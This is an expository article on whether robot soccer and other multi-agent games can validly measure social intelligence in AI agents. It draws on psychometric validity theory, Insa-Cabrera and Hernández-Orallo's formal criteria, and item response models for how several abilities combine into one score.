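# Measuring social intelligence with robot soccer and other tests that mix several abilities

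## Social ability, other abilities and what a test score means

Social intelligence is the ability to do well when the outcome depends on understanding, anticipating or influencing other agents. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. To measure this ability in machines, researchers often put several agents in one environment, let them cooperate or compete, and record how well they do. Robot soccer is a long-standing environment of this kind. It is a mixed test, meaning that its score depends on several abilities at once. For example, a robot that anticipates its teammates very well still loses if it keeps falling over. Most of the difficulty in using soccer, or any similar game, to measure social intelligence comes from this mixing of abilities.

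### What one goal requires

One example is a goal in a simulated match under the 3D simulation league rules of RoboCup (2026), the international robot soccer competition. Two teams of seven humanoid robots play two five-minute halves on a field 55 metres long, and a separate program controls each robot.

A midfielder's program first has to find the ball. The developer Stefan Glaser explained in Robohub's *Tackling the 3D Simulation League* (2025) that the simulator sends each program a list of detected objects instead of a camera picture. The list covers only objects within 60 degrees of straight ahead and gives a label, a direction and a slightly noisy distance for each. The robot then has to walk to the ball, which means controlling the motors in its legs and arms without losing balance. Since the ball is rolling, the program also has to estimate where it will be when the robot arrives.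 Meanwhile a teammate is running towards the right side of the goal, and a defender stands nearby. The midfielder passes, and the teammate kicks the ball past a goalkeeper that had stepped the other way.

A robot alone on the field would still need to find the ball, walk and kick, so these are not social abilities. This suggests a rough criterion, that an ability is social if the robot no longer needs it when the other players are removed. By that criterion, predicting the path of a rolling ball is not social either, at least until another player touches it.

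Choosing the pass is at least partly social, because the right choice depends on what the teammate does next. But it also depends on geometry (whether the line to the teammate is free) and on the ability to kick a ball that far in that direction. Bruurs, a member of the Eindhoven team Tech United, told Cursor in *Tech United robot soccer team in South Korea for RoboCup* (2026) that passing and intercepting passes is harder than dribbling alone. The extra difficulty could come from reading the other player, from kicking precisely, or from both, so even a count of completed passes would measure a mix of abilities.

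Whether anticipating the defender is a social ability is disputable. Suppose the defender is moving left at one metre per second. The midfielder's program can predict that the defender will be one metre further left a second from now, using the same calculation it applies to the ball. Alternatively, it can model what the defender is trying to do. The defender expects a shot, is covering the near side of the goal, and will turn back as soon as the ball goes elsewhere. The two methods give the same answer until the defender reacts to the midfielder. A goal scored before then is no evidence that the program represents the defender as anything more than a moving object. One could still call the extrapolation social because it helps the agent do well against others, but then the same skill would be social when applied to a defender and non-social when applied to a ball.

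The same people usually wrote both teammates' programs, which complicates testing whether one player can anticipate the other. If the midfielder passes to the right because both programs contain the rule "attack on the right", neither has worked out anything about the other during the match, because the developers coordinated them beforehand.

### RoboCup and its simulation leagues

RoboCup mixes these abilities on purpose. RoboCup's *Objective* sets the goal that by the middle of the century a team of autonomous humanoid robots should beat the reigning World Cup winners under official rules. The organisers proposed soccer as a successor to chess, then the standard problem for artificial intelligence. Unlike in chess, the situation in soccer changes in real time, each robot sees only part of it, and control is spread over the team. RoboCup describes an "integrated research task" that includes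 vision, motor control, planning, strategy and multi-agent systems. This is a sensible way to advance robotics, because a useful robot needs these abilities together, and the mix is a problem only when someone tries to measure one of them from the result.

Two of the leagues are entirely simulated. In the 2D league, each side has eleven player programs and a coach program, according to the *Overview* in RoboCup's simulator manual. The players' bodies are very abstract and don't have to balance. According to RoboCup's *Soccer Client*, a player acts by sending short commands such as "turn" with an angle, "dash" with a power between −100 and 100, or "kick" with a power and a direction. Klaus Dorer, one of the organisers of the 3D league, told Robohub that the main focus in 2D is team strategy.

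The 2D league also demands abilities other than strategy. According to *Team Sports for Game AI Benchmarking Revisited* (Mozgovoy, Preuss and Bidarra, 2021), a skilful 2D system must turn a decision such as running ten metres with the ball into a series of small kicks and dashes, reason from noisy and limited sight and sound, and be good at corners, penalties and other set pieces. It must also exchange messages over low-bandwidth channels, assign roles according to each player's skills, and adapt when the referee removes a player. Computing speed matters too, because the simulator runs in short cycles and a player program that sends its command too late misses the chance to act.

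The history of the 3D league, which simulates humanoid bodies, shows how far the emphasis of a test can shift while the game stays the same. RoboCup's *3D History* records that the players were spheres from 2004 to 2006. When a humanoid model arrived in 2007, the aim of the competition shifted from strategic behaviour towards walking, kicking, turning and standing up. Research later returned slowly to team behaviour. A win in 2007 presumably revealed more about walking and less about strategy than a win in 2006, though both were recorded simply as wins. For 2026 the league adopted a simulator with more realistic physics, which Dorer had expected to make it harder at first for teams to control their robots.

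The current rules reflect both kinds of demand. If an outfield robot fails to stand up for 30 seconds, the referee repositions it. Players may communicate only through the simulator, in messages of at most ten bytes that only nearby players may hear. Kick-offs, free kicks and corners are indirect, so a goal counts only if another player touches the ball first, although after a kick-off that player can be an opponent. All of this affects the ranking through match results, which earn three points for a win and one for a tie, with goal difference separating teams that are level on points.

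Developers separate team behaviour from individual skills in their software, but the final score of a match reflects both together. *B-Human '26* (2026) describes a program for real humanoid robots with one layer for team behaviour and another for individual skills. Walking, kicking and standing up form a further group of motion skills, which the team trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial, error and reward. Other developers divide the abilities differently. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) classes receiving a pass as a low-level motor skill, alongside walking, dribbling and kicking, even though it requires a teammate.

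### From a win to an ability

Using a match to measure social ability means inferring from a team's win that its agents are more socially able. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has terms for judging such inferences. A construct is the ability that testers want to measure, as distinct from the test score. Validity is the degree to which the score reflects the whole construct and nothing else.

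Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, attaches validity to the meaning that people give to test scores rather than to the test itself. The same league table can therefore be good evidence that a team plays better soccer but poor evidence that its agents understand others better. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, adds that validity is "a matter of degree".

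Messick names two main threats to validity and holds that both affect every assessment. A test may be too broad, so that abilities outside the construct cause differences in the scores. Psychometricians call this construct-irrelevant variance (contamination, for short). A test may also be too narrow and leave out part of the construct. They call this construct underrepresentation (under-coverage, for short).

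Contamination can make a score too low or too high. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so that poor readers who know the subject score too low. A team of robots that anticipate well but walk badly also scores too low. Irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, as when a musician taking a sight-reading test already knows the piece. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the example of a candidate who copies an AI's answer in a test of skill at using AI. In soccer, a robot that can score from the halfway line hardly needs to anticipate other players. The 3D league's fair-play rule removes one source of irrelevant easiness by forbidding behaviour that exploits weaknesses of the simulation, but a strong kick is legal.

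Whether walking or kicking counts as contamination depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who only wants to predict next week's result should want the test to reflect every ability that helps to win. Messick allows this for tests used purely to predict a performance, and calls the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of a test of "mathematical power". Similarly, predicting the path of the ball is part of soccer ability, but in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) named it as the contaminant when they judged robot soccer invalid as a test of social intelligence.

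Another ability contaminates a test score only if the agents differ in it. If every team used identical walking software on identical robots, every goal would still require walking, but differences in walking ability could not explain who won. Part of the 2D league has come close to this. After the Helios team released its base code, around 80% of the other teams gave up their own and switched to it, according to Mozgovoy and colleagues. When teams share low-level code, a difference in results is somewhat more likely to come from higher-level decisions, though many of those decisions are not social.

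Even if other abilities didn't affect the score, robot soccer would still test only part of social intelligence. It requires teams to coordinate and outwit opponents, but gives them almost no chance to persuade, bargain, detect lies or decide whom to trust, because the rules fix who is on each side and a ten-byte message leaves little room for argument. A team could therefore excel at the social part of soccer and still be unable to negotiate.

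The inference can also fail earlier because the result was luck, which is a problem of reliability. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as the agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible. Replaying the same fixture is such an attempt, and averaging over many repetitions makes the result more reliable. But repetition does not reduce contamination, which Messick defines as a kind of *reliable* variance. If one team wins because its robots walk faster, it will keep winning for that reason however many matches are played.

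A style of play that beats one opponent may fail against another. A win is also the result of the whole team, whereas the conclusion is about the individual agents. One outstanding player may have been responsible for the win, or the social understanding may have been the developers' rather than the agents', as with the rule "attack on the right".

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Campbell and Fiske ask for two kinds of evidence about what a test score reflects. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same ability, preferably ones that work very differently. Discriminant evidence is a lack of strong agreement with measures of other abilities. They cite 1954 guidance from the American Psychological Association that a test's weak correlation with athletic ability can count in its favor as much as a strong correlation with reading comprehension. This example applies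 directly to robot soccer, where a weak correlation with athletic ability would help support reading the score as a measure of social ability.

Their procedure needs at least two abilities and at least two methods, because every test combines an ability with some particular way of measuring it, and both affect the score. Suppose that researchers want to measure anticipation of others (A) and motor control (M), first in simulated soccer and then in a task in which robots carry furniture. Each robot gets four scores: A₁ and M₁ from soccer, A₂ and M₂ from carrying. Write r for the correlation between two sets of scores across all the robots, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Campbell and Fiske's first three requirements then become:

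- r(A₁, A₂) is clearly above zero. This is the convergent part.
- r(A₁, A₂) is higher than r(A₁, M₂) and r(M₁, A₂), which have neither the ability nor the method in common.
- r(A₁, A₂) is higher than r(A₁, M₁) and r(A₂, M₂), which share a method but not an ability.

(The fourth requirement, that the abilities should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, can only be checked with three or more abilities.) A mixed test is most likely to fail the third requirement. If robots that walk well also get high "anticipation" scores in soccer, but their anticipation scores in soccer and in carrying barely agree, then the soccer "anticipation" score largely measures how well a robot copes with soccer. Campbell and Fiske give an invented example in which two different traits correlate at 0.51 when measured by the same method and at 0.22 when measured by different methods. They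 attribute the gap to the method.

So a test can fail because it agrees too well with a measure of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of social intelligence in people. Designers of AI tests have often skipped such checks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and slightly less than half had no reported validation of the construct. Researchers have begun to adopt the two kinds of evidence from psychology, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies them to 56 AI benchmarks.

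Correlations across robot teams need careful interpretation. A laboratory with many good engineers may produce robots that both walk and coordinate well. The two scores would then rise and fall together across teams even if each measured what it should, so a low discriminant score would not prove contamination. Messick thought that studying how scores respond to deliberate changes was probably more informative than studying patterns of correlation. In robot soccer, researchers could slow a team's robots while keeping their decisions the same, or alter their decisions while keeping their speed the same, and measure how much the score changes.

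## Formal criteria for a social test, and why robot soccer was judged invalid

Researchers have mostly tested social intelligence through tasks that people associate with it, such as making eye contact or matching an emotion to a face. In 2014, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo instead began by defining social intelligence in a way that applies to any agent. They listed the properties a test based on this definition should have and checked five well-known games against the list. They judged all five invalid, but robot soccer was the only one they rejected for testing abilities besides social intelligence.

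### Social intelligence as an average reward

By this definition, an agent is socially intelligent if it performs well among other agents, whether or not it is generous, open or extroverted. An environment has a fixed number of slots for agents, and the list of agents that fills them is called the line-up. Five-a-side robot soccer, for example, has slots 1 to 5 for one team and slots 6 to 10 for the other. At each step every agent receives an observation, acts and receives a reward between −1 and 1. Two slots belong to the same team if they always receive the same reward.

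The social intelligence Υ of an agent π is its expected reward, averaged over environments, slots and line-ups:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · w(i, μ) · w(l) · R(π, μ, i, l)

The sum runs over every combination of μ, i and l. The symbols mean the following:

- μ is an environment from a chosen set M, and w(μ) is the weight that the tester gives it.
- i is the slot that π occupies in μ, and w(i, μ) is the weight of that slot. A tester could, for instance, give the goalkeeper's slot less weight than a striker's.
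- l is one way of filling the remaining slots with agents from a chosen set Π, and w(l) is its weight.
- R is the average reward per step that π can expect in that slot, in that environment and with those other agents.

If each set of weights adds up to 1, Υ also lies between −1 and 1. The sum often has too many terms to compute, so an actual test samples a finite number of trials from it.

When results are averaged over line-ups, an agent that wins only because of brilliant teammates loses that advantage, since it also has to play with poor ones. But averaging, like replaying a fixture, does not remove contamination, because the agent brings its own non-social abilities into every line-up.

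### How the choice of agents and environments decides what the score measures

The formula leaves M, Π and all the weights open, and Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call it only a "skeleton" of a definition. Different choices for these can reverse the ranking of the same two agents. Suppose agent A runs fast and ignores everybody, while agent B is slower but anticipates others. Against opponents that follow a fixed routine, A averages 0.8 and B averages 0.5. Against opponents that adapt, A averages 0.1 and B averages 0.6. If the routine opponents carry 90% of the weight, A's total is 0.73 and B's is 0.51. If they carry 10%, A's total is 0.17 and B's is 0.59.

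The choice of environments matters just as much. The definition allows environments with a single slot, so if M contained only mazes for one agent, Υ would be an ordinary measure of maze-solving. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore want to "subtract" from the sum all problems that an agent can solve by general intelligence alone and those in which no kind of intelligence helps. They mean leaving these problems out of the test, not correcting the scores afterwards.

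To see how much depends on Π, they worked out or estimated how the best and worst choices of other agents would affect each game. In all five games, the worst choice, such as a Π whose agents all behave identically, makes the other agents irrelevant to what the evaluated agent does and earns. The best choice helps more in some games than in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a tester can choose the other agents so that any evaluated agent's reward depends on which of them it meets. For soccer, they estimated that no choice guarantees this.

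Under the definition, the evaluated agent plays with varied teammates. RoboCup teams usually field only their own developers' programs, so a league table does not estimate Υ for any single agent.

### Two agents in two mazes

An environment can contain several agents without involving any social behaviour. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo show this with a maze that one agent has to escape. The designer copies the maze, puts a second agent in the copy, and treats the two mazes as one environment with two slots. Neither agent can see or obstruct the other.

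The designer can now let each agent keep its own reward, rescale the rewards so that they always add up to zero, give both agents the average, or use a partly random mixture. The environment looks competitive when the rewards add up to zero, because one agent's gain is the other's loss, and cooperative when the rewards are averaged, but each agent is still only solving a maze.

Correlated rewards are therefore no evidence of interaction. This also applies to soccer, where all members of a team share the result, so a striker that stands still throughout a won match gets the same reward as the teammate that scored.

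### Dependency and anticipation

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo propose measures based on substitution to detect real interaction. The tester keeps the evaluated agent, replaces the other agents and records what changes.

Action dependency is the degree to which the evaluated agent's actions change depending on which other agents are present. The tester can compare two sequences of actions by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other, or by comparing how often each action occurs. An agent that acts exactly the same whoever is present has an action dependency of 0.

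Reward dependency is the corresponding measure for rewards. For an agent π in a given slot it is

RD(π) = Σ w(u) · w(v) · Δ(R(u), R(v)) ÷ Σ w(u) · w(v)

Here u and v are two different line-ups for the other slots, and both sums run over all such pairs. R(u) is the average reward π can expect with u, and Δ measures how far two rewards differ. In the simplest version, Δ is 1 if the rewards differ and 0 if they are equal. RD is then the probability that two different line-ups, drawn according to their weights, give π different expected rewards. For example, if three equally weighted line-ups give π expected rewards of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2, two of the three pairs differ, so RD is 2/3.

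A tester needs both measures, because either kind of dependency can occur without the other. For example, two agents may constantly react to each other without affecting each other's rewards.

Slot reward dependency, unlike the previous two measures, shows whether the agents help or harm each other. It is the correlation between the rewards in two slots as the line-up changes. Averaged over all pairs of slots, it ranges from −1 for pure competition to 1 for pure cooperation. Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, always has a value of −1. The prisoner's dilemma can have any value in the range, because the players choose whether to cooperate. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo consider this flexibility an advantage.

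The remaining two measures concern anticipation, which comes closest to what people mean by understanding others. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo admit that a formal account of it is "very elusive" and approximate it, using an agent that acts at random as the baseline. Competitive anticipation is half the difference between an agent's reward against a given opponent and its reward against a random one. They reason that an agent can exploit a predictable opponent better than an unpredictable one. For cooperative anticipation, the tester adds the rewards that two teammates get together, subtracts what each gets with a random partner, and divides by four.

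These measures do not fully exclude the two mazes that motivated them. Suppose escaping earns 1, a random agent earns 0 on average, and both agents receive the average of their two rewards. Two good maze-solvers then get 1 each, or 2 in total. If one of them is paired with a random agent instead, each agent gets ½, or 1 in total. The solvers' cooperative anticipation is therefore (2 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.25, although neither has anticipated anything. Reward dependency is also positive, because a better partner raises the average. Action dependency is correctly zero if both agents run fixed programs. But if one of them learns from its rewards, its partner's success affects what it learns and therefore how it acts, so action dependency can be positive too.

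Competitive anticipation has a different problem in soccer. A random opponent is easy to beat, so a capable agent will usually earn less against a purposeful one. The agent's score for competitive anticipation will therefore usually be negative, even if it anticipates the purposeful opponent perfectly.

### Dependence without understanding

High dependency can also have purely physical causes. In Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's example of action dependency in soccer, one robot knocks another over, and the fallen robot can then only stand up. Its actions depend on the other robot, but a strong gust of wind would have had the same effect.

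Rewards can depend on others for equally simple reasons. A faster opponent reaches the ball first and lowers the evaluated agent's reward, even if neither understands the other. In the simplest version of reward dependency, replacing an opponent with a slightly faster one counts as much as replacing it with one that works out the evaluated agent's plans.

Earlier experiments by the same group show how large a non-social effect can be. In *On Measuring Social Intelligence* (2012), Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo placed simple learning programs in a space of nine connected cells. Two special agents, Good and Evil, moved through the space in a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards for the others to collect. Three of the tested agents used Q-learning or a close variant, and a fourth moved at random. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimated value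 for each action in each situation.

On their own, the three learners approached an average reward of 0.5 after 10,000 steps. When they competed with each other and a random agent in the same space, none of them reached 0.02 in the same number of steps. Sharing the rewards explains only a small part of this drop, because the three learners' scores together came to less than 0.06. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blame the random agent for making the learners' tables much larger. The learners must treat each position of an extra agent as a separate situation, so in a space of nine cells it can multiply the number of situations by up to nine. The researchers then removed the random agent and allowed 100,000 steps. Two learners came close to 0.2 and the third reached about 0.1. Because the researchers changed two things at once, we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the improvement came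 from removing the random agent.

A random agent has no intentions to understand, so the collapse in the learners' performance shows that they coped badly with noise and large tables, not that they misjudged anyone. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues still suggest that it might be possible to evaluate social intelligence with less intelligent agents as company, since even very simple ones make a test much harder. This seems optimistic, because a test can become harder without requiring more social intelligence.

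A longer version of the study, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, supports this objection. It includes two agents with built-in rules. The "oracle" knows where Good will be next and goes there if it can. The "trivial follower" steps towards Good when Good is in a neighbouring cell, and otherwise moves at random while trying to avoid Evil. When all six agents competed, the learners did about as badly as the random agent, but these two still collected substantial rewards, even though neither of their rules involves working out what a rival will do.

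In the cooperative setting, where all the agents received the average of everyone's rewards, the learners did even worse than in competition when the random agent was present. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute this to the learners no longer being able to tell whether their own actions or someone else's had earned the reward. A low cooperative score may therefore reflect difficulty in learning from feedback, even if the agent would coordinate well once trained.

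In the last experiment, a team of two Q-learning agents competed against a team of two agents using a variant called SARSA. The teams did not differ significantly, but within each team one member typically scored about 0.1 and the other almost nothing. Part of this gap is an artefact of the researchers always listing the better member first, since sorting two noisy scores creates a gap even between equally good agents. If the rest is real, a shared team reward can hide a large difference between teammates.

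### Generality, specificity and the five verdicts

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo divide validity into generality, which is freedom from under-coverage, and specificity, which is freedom from contamination.

To be general, a test must vary both the environments and the other agents. A test with a single environment favors specialists such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which played chess very well but could do nothing else. The other agents should include random agents, agents with fixed routines, learners, humans, and agents of both low and high social intelligence.

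Specificity would ideally require a test to measure social intelligence in isolation. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo consider this very hard to achieve, so they allow a test to involve other abilities if their roles are "minor, or are taken for granted for all agents".

They also say that validity, unlike the other properties, cannot be formalised, because it concerns how well a definition matches an intuitive notion. Their verdicts on the five games are therefore judgements, informed but not determined by the measures of dependency and anticipation.

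| Game | Why they judged it invalid |
|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Too narrow. It involves only competition, and a random player does equally well against every opponent. |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Too narrow. It has no cooperation within a team, and some simple strategies force any opponent into a bad result. |
| Predator-prey (three predators chase one prey on a small grid) | Useful only at low levels. Predators that coordinate well always catch the prey. |
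| Pac-Man (ghosts chase the player through a maze) | Useful only at low levels. Highly intelligent ghosts leave the player no chance. |
| RoboCup soccer | Too broad. It also tests other abilities, such as understanding motion. |

Soccer avoids the faults of the other four. It combines competition between teams with cooperation inside them, and it becomes harder as the players improve, so it can distinguish agents at many skill levels. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo see reasons to consider it valid in principle, but they reject it because players also need other abilities, such as predicting how the ball will move after a kick. Their separate objection is that soccer results are unreliable, since small decisions and luck can change a match.

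### How strong the case against soccer is

The analysis of soccer is much less rigorous than that of the simpler games. For matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma and predator-prey, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo derived most of the values mathematically. Soccer allows too many situations for this, so they estimated the values informally.

At least one of the paper's estimates, a slot reward dependency of 0 for soccer, does not follow from its formula. A value of 0 means an even balance of cooperation and competition. In a five-a-side match there are 40 ordered pairs of teammates, whose rewards have a correlation of 1, and 50 ordered pairs of opponents, whose rewards have a correlation of −1. With equal weights the average is (40 − 50) ÷ 90 = −1/9, which is slightly competitive. For predator-prey, the same calculation gives six pairs of each kind and a value of exactly 0, as the paper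 proves. The error for soccer is small and does not affect the verdict on validity, but it shows how rough the soccer values are.

The objection to soccer also applies to other games on the list, which is a more serious weakness. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo note that any environment with a space tests some spatial ability. They write that in theory one should calculate how much of the result comes from this ability and subtract it, but that this "seems very difficult". Predators on a grid and ghosts in a maze need spatial ability too, yet neither game failed for that reason. Soccer presumably demands far more spatial ability than a small grid does, especially with real robots, but Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo offer no way to measure this demand and no threshold above which it stops being minor.

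The paper's list of features for a better environment does not directly limit the role of other abilities, even though that role was the reason for rejecting soccer. The features are at least two teams with at least two members each, agents that affect one another's rewards and available actions, bounded rewards, symmetrical slots, varied spaces and no easy equilibria (situations in which all the intelligent agents settle on the same actions). Soccer already has several of these. The closest the paper comes to limiting other abilities is a suggestion, outside the list, to use environments so varied that those abilities do not bias the result on average.

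Some form of soccer might still be valid under the exception for abilities that testers can take for granted. If the organisers of a simulated league gave every player the same programs for walking, kicking and predicting the ball's path, the stated objection would no longer apply. The shared base code in RoboCup's 2D league already partly meets this condition.

This solution would work only if the shared skills were good enough for social ability to matter, because knowing where a teammate will run is useless if no robot can pass that far. Teams would also still differ in other non-social abilities, such as planning and deciding when to shoot. Each of these would have to be equal across teams or have only a minor effect, and measuring that effect requires an experiment that changes only that ability. Even then, soccer would be only one environment, and a general test requires many.

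So ordinary RoboCup results, which come from teams with unequal skills, should not be read as a measure of social intelligence alone, but the argument does not show that every possible version of soccer is invalid.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo leave this question open in their later paper, *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (2015), where they repeat the exception in nearly the same words. They list what a tester has to specify: the environments, the agents, the weights, a definition and a procedure for sampling trials. They also concede that validity, reliability, efficiency, bounded rewards and symmetry are not enough to establish whether an environment is suitable, and that researchers need to analyse how the agents interact as well.

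Insa Cabrera (2016) also warns, in *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence*, that agents in a multi-agent test may not fully use their social abilities, because some could deliberately ignore the others and follow their own strategy. The thesis also tests the definition experimentally, partly to find out whether it really focuses on social intelligence. The experiments use variants of Q-learning in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in the kind of space with Good and Evil from the 2012 study, and in predator-prey. They do not include soccer, so they cannot show how large a part understanding motion plays in soccer results.

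## How several abilities combine into one score

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo would have liked to calculate how much of a result comes from spatial ability and subtract it. This works only if the score is the sum of each ability's contribution, which isn't true of many tasks. How much we can learn about social skill from a score depends on how that skill combines with the others and on which agents take the test.

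### A sum, a product and a threshold

Suppose that a score depends on only two abilities, motor skill m and social skill s, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Three simple rules could combine them:

- A weighted sum, such as ½m + ½s. Strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. This would suit a league in which a team can get its goals either by outrunning the defence or by choosing good passes.
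- A product, m × s. If a robot picks the right pass with probability s and kicks accurately with an independent probability m, the pass succeeds with probability m × s. Each ability limits the other.
- A threshold, where the score is s if m reaches a certain level and 0 otherwise. A robot that can't stand up gains nothing from reading the game well, but beyond some point better walking no longer matters.

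Agent A is athletic, with (m, s) = (0.9, 0.3), and agent B is perceptive, with (m, s) = (0.3, 0.9). The threshold here is m = 0.5.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Gain for A if s rises by 0.1 | Gain for B if s rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Threshold | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Both agents score 0.27 under the product rule, even though B has three times A's social skill. The sum also gives them equal scores, and the threshold rule ranks A higher.

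Under the product rule, a gain in social skill also raises the score more when motor skill is higher. The same improvement in s adds 0.09 to A's score but only 0.03 to B's. Developers who improved B's anticipation might wrongly conclude that they had barely improved it.

Subtracting m from a product gives meaningless values (−0.63 for A and −0.03 for B), so a tester who knew m would have to divide by it. Dividing by a small number magnifies errors. If the measured score is off by 0.03, the estimate of s is off by about 0.03 for A and 0.1 for B. Under the threshold rule, no calculation can recover B's social skill from a score of 0.

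Motor skill can also make a test *less* sensitive to social skill, by offering a way around it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the similar case of candidates who copy an AI's answer when they can't do the human part of a task. If F is the probability that they can do it, and c the probability that the copied answer succeeds, the total probability of success is

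P = c + (1 − c) × F

In soccer, F could be the chance that a passing move works, and c the chance that a long shot scores when the passing move fails. If c is 0.2, raising F by 0.1 raises P by 0.08. If a stronger kick raises c to 0.8, the same improvement in passing raises P by only 0.02. The paper shows that the fallback multiplies the information a result gives about the candidate by 1 − c/P. With F at 0.5, this factor is about 0.67 when c is 0.2 and 0.11 when c is 0.8.

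A real match probably mixes all of these rules, since a robot must be able to stand, needs both judgement and accuracy to pass, and can sometimes score without passing.

### Compensatory and non-compensatory models

Psychometricians have formal versions of these rules in item response theory, which models the probability that a particular person succeeds at a particular task. In the simplest version the person has an ability θ, the task has a difficulty b on the same scale, and

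P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A person whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Someone whose ability is two units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and someone two units below it, 12%.

This version assumes that only one ability matters. Ackerman, Gierl and Walker (2025), in *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests*, point out that many tests inherently measure two or more. Multidimensional item response theory therefore gives each person several abilities. For motor and social skill, the two main kinds of model are:

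- Compensatory: P = σ(aₘm + aₛs − d). The task has a single difficulty d, and the weights aₘ and aₛ set how much each ability counts.
- Non-compensatory: P = σ(m − bₘ) × σ(s − bₛ). The task has a separate difficulty for each ability.

An ability of 0 is average. If both weights are 1 and all difficulties are 0, the compensatory model gives a robot with m = 2 and s = −2 a 50% chance of success, the same as an average robot. The non-compensatory model gives it 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%, compared with 25% for an average robot. If its motor skill rises to 4, its chance rises to 88% in the compensatory model but only to about 12% in the non-compensatory one. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, as Briggs explains in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*.

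Even in the compensatory model, the effect of social skill on the success rate depends on motor skill, because the probability curve flattens near 0 and 1. Raising s from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the success rate of a robot with m = 0, but only about one point for a robot with m = 4, which already succeeds 98% of the time.

The non-compensatory model also includes the threshold rule as a limiting case. Multiplying m − bₘ by a very large number makes the first factor jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1 at bₘ, so above this level only s matters. Related models use explicit thresholds for every ability. One version, from *The Generalized Cognitive Diagnosis Model Framework for Polytomous Attributes*, predicts success only for people who reach the required level in every required skill. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies to AI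 benchmarks an all-or-nothing model that allows for slips and lucky guesses.

The right model depends on the task. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which takes both fractions and algebra. Extra skill at one doesn't make up for a lack of the other.

Some evidence suggests that abilities also limit each other in AI systems. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,040 planning problems and compared statistical models of the results. A non-compensatory model with two abilities predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, against 84.7% for a model with a single ability. The two-ability model also did best on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. One ability concerned the immediate effects of actions and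 the other concerned which goals and states are reachable, so neither was social.

A compensatory model with two abilities did barely better than a model with one, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that one ability can't make up for a lack of the other. But their compensatory model adds the two abilities with equal weights for every problem. It makes the same predictions for any two language models with the same total, as if each had a single ability, so it could hardly have done better. The results support two abilities over one, but they don't rule out a sum whose weights vary from problem to problem.

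Researchers often use compensatory models even where the non-compensatory assumption seems more natural. A key reason, according to *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (Tamano and Mochihashi, 2026), is that non-compensatory models need more data and still give less precise estimates. On average, the two kinds of model estimate skills about equally well, but compensatory models make large errors for people with uneven skills. These people fail tasks that a compensatory model predicts they will solve, so the model underestimates their skills, especially the stronger one. A compensatory analysis of soccer results could therefore seriously underestimate the social skill of a robot that reads the game well but kicks badly.

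### How the field of competitors changes what a score measures

The more agents differ in an ability the test isn't meant to measure, the more that ability distorts their scores. The effect is easy to calculate when the score is a simple sum of the abilities.

Let the score be m + s, with equal weights, and let the two skills be uncorrelated. The variance of the score (the square of its standard deviation) is then the sum of the two variances. Suppose that motor skill has a standard deviation of 2 across the field and social skill one of 0.5. Social skill explains

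0.5² ÷ (2² + 0.5²) = 0.25 ÷ 4.25 ≈ 6%

of the variance in scores. Now suppose that most teams adopt similar walking software, and the standard deviation of motor skill narrows to 0.25. Social skill then explains

0.5² ÷ (0.25² + 0.5²) = 0.25 ÷ 0.3125 = 80%

Neither the teams' social skills nor the scoring rule has changed. Giving two skills equal weight therefore doesn't make them equally important. In the original field, the organisers would have to weight social skill four times as heavily as motor skill for each to explain half of the variance.

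The threshold rule can produce an even larger shift. Suppose that social skill has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that half of the robots, regardless of their social skill, fall short of the motor threshold and score 0. Only about 7% of the variance in scores comes from differences in social skill, compared with all of it when every robot passes the threshold.

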